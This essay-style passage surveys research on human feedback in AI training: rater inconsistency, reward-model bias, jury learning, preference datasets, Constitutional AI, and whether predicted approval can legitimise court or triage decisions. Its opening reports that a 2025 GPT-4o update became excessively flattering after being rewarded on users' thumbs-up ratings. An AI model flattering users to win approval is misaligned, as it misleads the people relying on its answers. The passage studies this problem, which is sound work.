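In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and then withdrew it because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said it believed that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can give medical advice a thumbs-up seconds after reading it, long before finding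 out whether it was any good. But OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a change to training meant to stop the model from agreeing with users more than it did before feedback, while otherwise keeping it as close as possible to the feedback-trained version. Even if this works, a model that already agreed too often would continue to do so.

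The usual checks on reward models can miss such problems because they mostly test how well a model picks the preferred answer. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, studied 27 models, most of them reward models, and examined five in detail. The leading models tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but favoured those about gender and occupation. Averaging the two tendencies could make a model look neutral. Across 24 models, those with higher benchmark scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (a correlation of 0.56). The correlation for gender was −0.37, which could be due to chance with so few models.

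Some ratings may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot from the wording of the question. They also note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. When they removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority judgement of whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

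That is a large change, but it does not prove that the new verdicts are better. Removing raters leaves a smaller sample, in which a close vote can flip by chance, and it can remove people from one group more than another. A consistency test also fails to catch a rater who always misunderstands the question in the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that working conditions may also cause errors by affecting raters' attention and mood, and so their choices.

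### Feedback from another setting

Feedback, like medical records, comes from particular people doing a particular task. Nearly all the comparisons in the HH and PRISM datasets are in English. A developer who uses them for a Hindi chatbot assumes that its users judge answers the same way the datasets' raters did.

The way a developer prompts a reward model can matter as much as the language. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested whether reward models scored morally acceptable everyday actions above unacceptable ones. The model that ranked highest on the standard benchmark got 39 per cent of matched pairs right when the prompt was a fixed, general question, and 99.6 per cent when the prompt included an explicit instruction. A developer who tested only one of these prompts could conclude either that the model had no moral judgement or that its judgement was almost perfect.

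Reward models can recognise ordinary norms. In a test with short stories, the five models chose between an action that followed a social norm and one that broke it, without being told the norm. They scored the acceptable action higher in 88 to 95 per cent of pairs. This is encouraging for everyday manners, though the models probably learned some of these norms from general text rather than feedback. It is weak evidence of how well they would judge who should get the last intensive care bed.

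Feedback also depends on which answers the raters see. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each chose between answers to 20 everyday prompts, and some of the answers reflected opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country. The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers almost always expressed secular values and emphasised individual self-expression. That range of answers matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

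Someone who wants a religious answer to a question about grief can't choose one if all the options are secular. The missing choices resemble selective labels, except that a language model rather than a judge or doctor limits what the data can record. Making the model's word choices more random did not reliably help, but asking one model to write four answers that represented diverse values raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15 to 60 per cent.

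Zhang and colleagues then tried to train models towards each of four kinds of value. With ordinary sets of answers, fine-tuning barely worked. With the more varied sets, the new models beat the originals in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. A language model, not people, chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that varied options make a preference learnable but doesn't show that human users were happier with the new models.

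### Majorities and juries

When raters disagree, developers often keep only the most common label. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, did this with a children's comic strip about good and bad behaviour. Three people chose the principles that each scene upheld or violated, and the researchers kept the most frequent choice. Agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.54), partly because one action can reflect several principles. The researchers then used GPT-4o to produce more consistent labels, which people checked. This may also have removed some real disagreement about which principles apply.

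Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement, fine-tuning models on the same pool of toxicity ratings each time.

| Labels used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Some of these differences may reflect the amount of data. Raters disagreed on 85 per cent of the answers, so requiring agreement discarded most of the examples. Keeping every rating gave about three times as many examples as keeping one per answer. But averaging the ratings, which also gives one label per answer, did almost as well as keeping them all. This suggests that a majority vote loses useful information about how strongly people felt. However, the experiment measured toxicity, and a less toxic model does not necessarily represent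 minorities better.

Jury learning makes the choice of whose views count explicit. Gordon and colleagues introduced it in 2022, mainly for detecting toxic comments. They trained a model to predict how each rater would label a comment. The user specifies a jury, for example by setting how many jurors should be women or Black. The system then fills the seats with simulated raters and combines their predicted labels.

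Suppose 20 of 100 raters belong to a group that a comment mocks. Of these, 18 find it offensive, compared with 8 of the other 80. A majority vote would allow the comment, since only 26 raters object. A jury of 12 with eight seats for the mocked group would be expected to cast 7.6 votes against the comment (8 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1) and reject it. When Gordon and colleagues asked people who moderate comments or build systems that classify them to design juries, their choices changed 14 per cent of the classifications.

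Someone still has to decide who fills the eight seats, but anyone can at least see and dispute that decision. The simulation also omits an important part of what real jurors do, which is to hear each other's reasons.

### Datasets that keep track of the raters

Jury learning needs data that link each judgement to a person. For PRISM, published in 2024, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held live conversations with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the answers. The dataset connects these ratings to a survey of each participant's background and views. The researchers concluded that it matters which people supply the feedback.

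Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, later released a larger dataset called Community Alignment, which uses the more varied answers from their experiments. They compare it with the two earlier ones:

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Choices linked to individual raters | No | Yes | Yes |
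| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The last row helps with the problem of the 60–40 split. If only one person answers each prompt, a researcher can't directly see whether people disagree. With ten or more people per prompt, the researcher can see the split and use the same people's other choices to check whether their views are consistent. In 44 per cent of the comparisons, raters also explained their choice, which could help distinguish differences in values from different interpretations of "helpful".

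Community Alignment covers five countries, and a subset of 2,215 raters has a balanced mix of ages, genders and ethnicities. That is better than 115 unidentified people, but knowing who the raters are does not make a model treat them fairly, because a developer can still merge their choices into one score and optimise it. Nor can a developer simply correct a finished reward model by prompting it. Elle prompted reward models to adopt a group's perspective and found no evidence that this overcame their biases.

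### Training from written principles

Developers can also write down what they want. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a written principle and revises it. The developer trains the model on the revised answers. A model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and the developer fits the reward model to these choices instead of human comparisons about harmfulness. In the original version, people still compared answers for helpfulness.

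Anyone can read the principles, so they are easier to criticise than thousands of anonymous choices. But a principle such as "choose the fairer answer" doesn't define fairness, so the model applies a notion of fairness learned largely from general text. A short definition of hate speech did not help Röttger's labellers to agree, so a brief principle probably does little to guide a model either.

Ali and colleagues object that fixing the principles in advance can impose the values of a small group of developers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried to address this with Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 US adults proposed principles and voted on each other's proposals. The organisers turned those with broad support into a constitution. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution in ideas and values, but it put more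 emphasis on objectivity and accessibility.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a test covering nine characteristics, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer. Public input changed the model, but the organisers merged and reworded the proposals, and people outside the United States had no say.

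Two later efforts changed documents, but neither shows on its own that a trained model behaves differently. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes Moral Graph Elicitation as an interview-style process in which a language model helps people explain which values should apply in a given situation, then reconciles those values into a target that participants endorse. Its developers tried it in 2024 with 500 Americans on divisive subjects such as abortion. Some 89 per cent thought the result was fair, even if other participants had not judged their value the wisest. In 2025, OpenAI compared its written rules for model behaviour with the views of more than 1,000 people in several countries and adopted some changes.

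### Attempts in triage and criminal justice

These datasets and public exercises concern chatbots and online comments, not decisions about patients or defendants. The closest medical example is probably a 2020 study of kidney exchanges by Freedman and colleagues. They asked members of the public which of two patients should receive a kidney, varying the patients' age, drinking and general health. They converted the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model and used the scores only to break ties between equally large sets of transplants, so the scores never reduced the number of transplants. Reward models use almost the same mathematics, but the kidney exchange was a simulation.

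In 2024, Hu and colleagues published 62 military and emergency triage scenarios to test whether language models could follow a chosen attribute, such as fairness or a concern with who deserves help. They instructed the models through prompts rather than training them on feedback. The work therefore shows that a model can follow a stated principle to some extent, but it does not show that a model can learn one from doctors' choices.

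In criminal justice, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people in 2018 which facts about a defendant are fair to use in predicting reoffending. They used the answers to choose the inputs for models trained on ProPublica's COMPAS data, but the models still learned to predict rearrest. None of these studies used a system trained on human feedback to make decisions about real patients or defendants.

A hospital trial would face the earlier problems in a harder form. If raters judged invented patients from short descriptions, the feedback would come from a different setting than a crowded emergency department. If only doctors rated the decisions, the feedback would leave out patients' views. Raters' approval would still be a proxy for good decisions, since a decision that looks sensible at first can prove wrong hours later.

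### Whether predicting approval is enough

Even if a reward model overcame these problems and perfectly predicted which sentence the public would approve of for every crime, a defendant might still reasonably object to a court that simply imposed that sentence. The defendant could not ask the raters for their reasons, challenge their understanding of the facts or vote them out. On this view, a decision is legitimate only if someone with the authority to make it can be held to account.

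Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who was one of Balagopalan's co-authors, helps explain what institutions add. In *What Is Law?* (2012), she and Barry Weingast argued that people can enforce rules together only if they know what others will count as a violation. A recognised institution, such as a court, can decide this publicly. People could not tell from even a perfect survey of private opinions which answer everyone else would act on.

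In 2018, Gillian Hadfield and Dylan Hadfield-Menell compared an AI system's reward to a contract. No contract covers every situation, so courts and shared norms fill the gaps. A worker whose contract says only to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, because everyone knows breaking it would be wrong. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes might knock the vase over. They argued that AI systems will need similar help from outside the reward, because developers cannot specify everything in advance. More feedback would cover more cases, but new ones would always arise, and someone with authority would have to decide them.

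In *Loomis*, the defendant was able to appeal, and although he lost, his case led to limits on COMPAS that bind other judges. Retraining a reward model might also change later decisions, but it would not give him a hearing.

One reply is that predictions of approval could inform institutions without replacing them. A sentencing commission might use jury learning to find out where groups disagree, then debate the question and publish a rule that courts could review. Ali and colleagues similarly argue that, in alignment generally, technical expertise should serve democratic inclusion rather than replace it. This answers the objection as long as the commission can reject the prediction in practice. If it always adopts the model's answer, its accountability is only formal.

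A second reply is that existing institutions do not always deserve the trust this argument places in them. Courts have enforced unjust laws, and people mistreated by police or hospitals may see a careful survey of their views as an improvement. Feedback can expose a gap between official norms and the views of the people who live under them. But it cannot establish what to do about the gap, because the majority may be unjust.

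In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues offered a more technical reply. They argued that social choice, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, should guide how developers combine conflicting feedback. A voting rule chosen in advance would be fairer than an average that nobody chose, and people could check whether a developer had followed it. The rule would not settle who may vote or what the vote may decide, questions that Hadfield assigns to institutions.

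The objection matters more when people cannot switch to another system. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's travel advice can use a different chatbot, so the company can reasonably choose the raters itself. A defendant cannot choose another court, nor an unconscious patient another triage system. Even if the reward model were perfect, a court or hospital would still need to adopt it openly, give reasons for its decisions and be able to overrule it.
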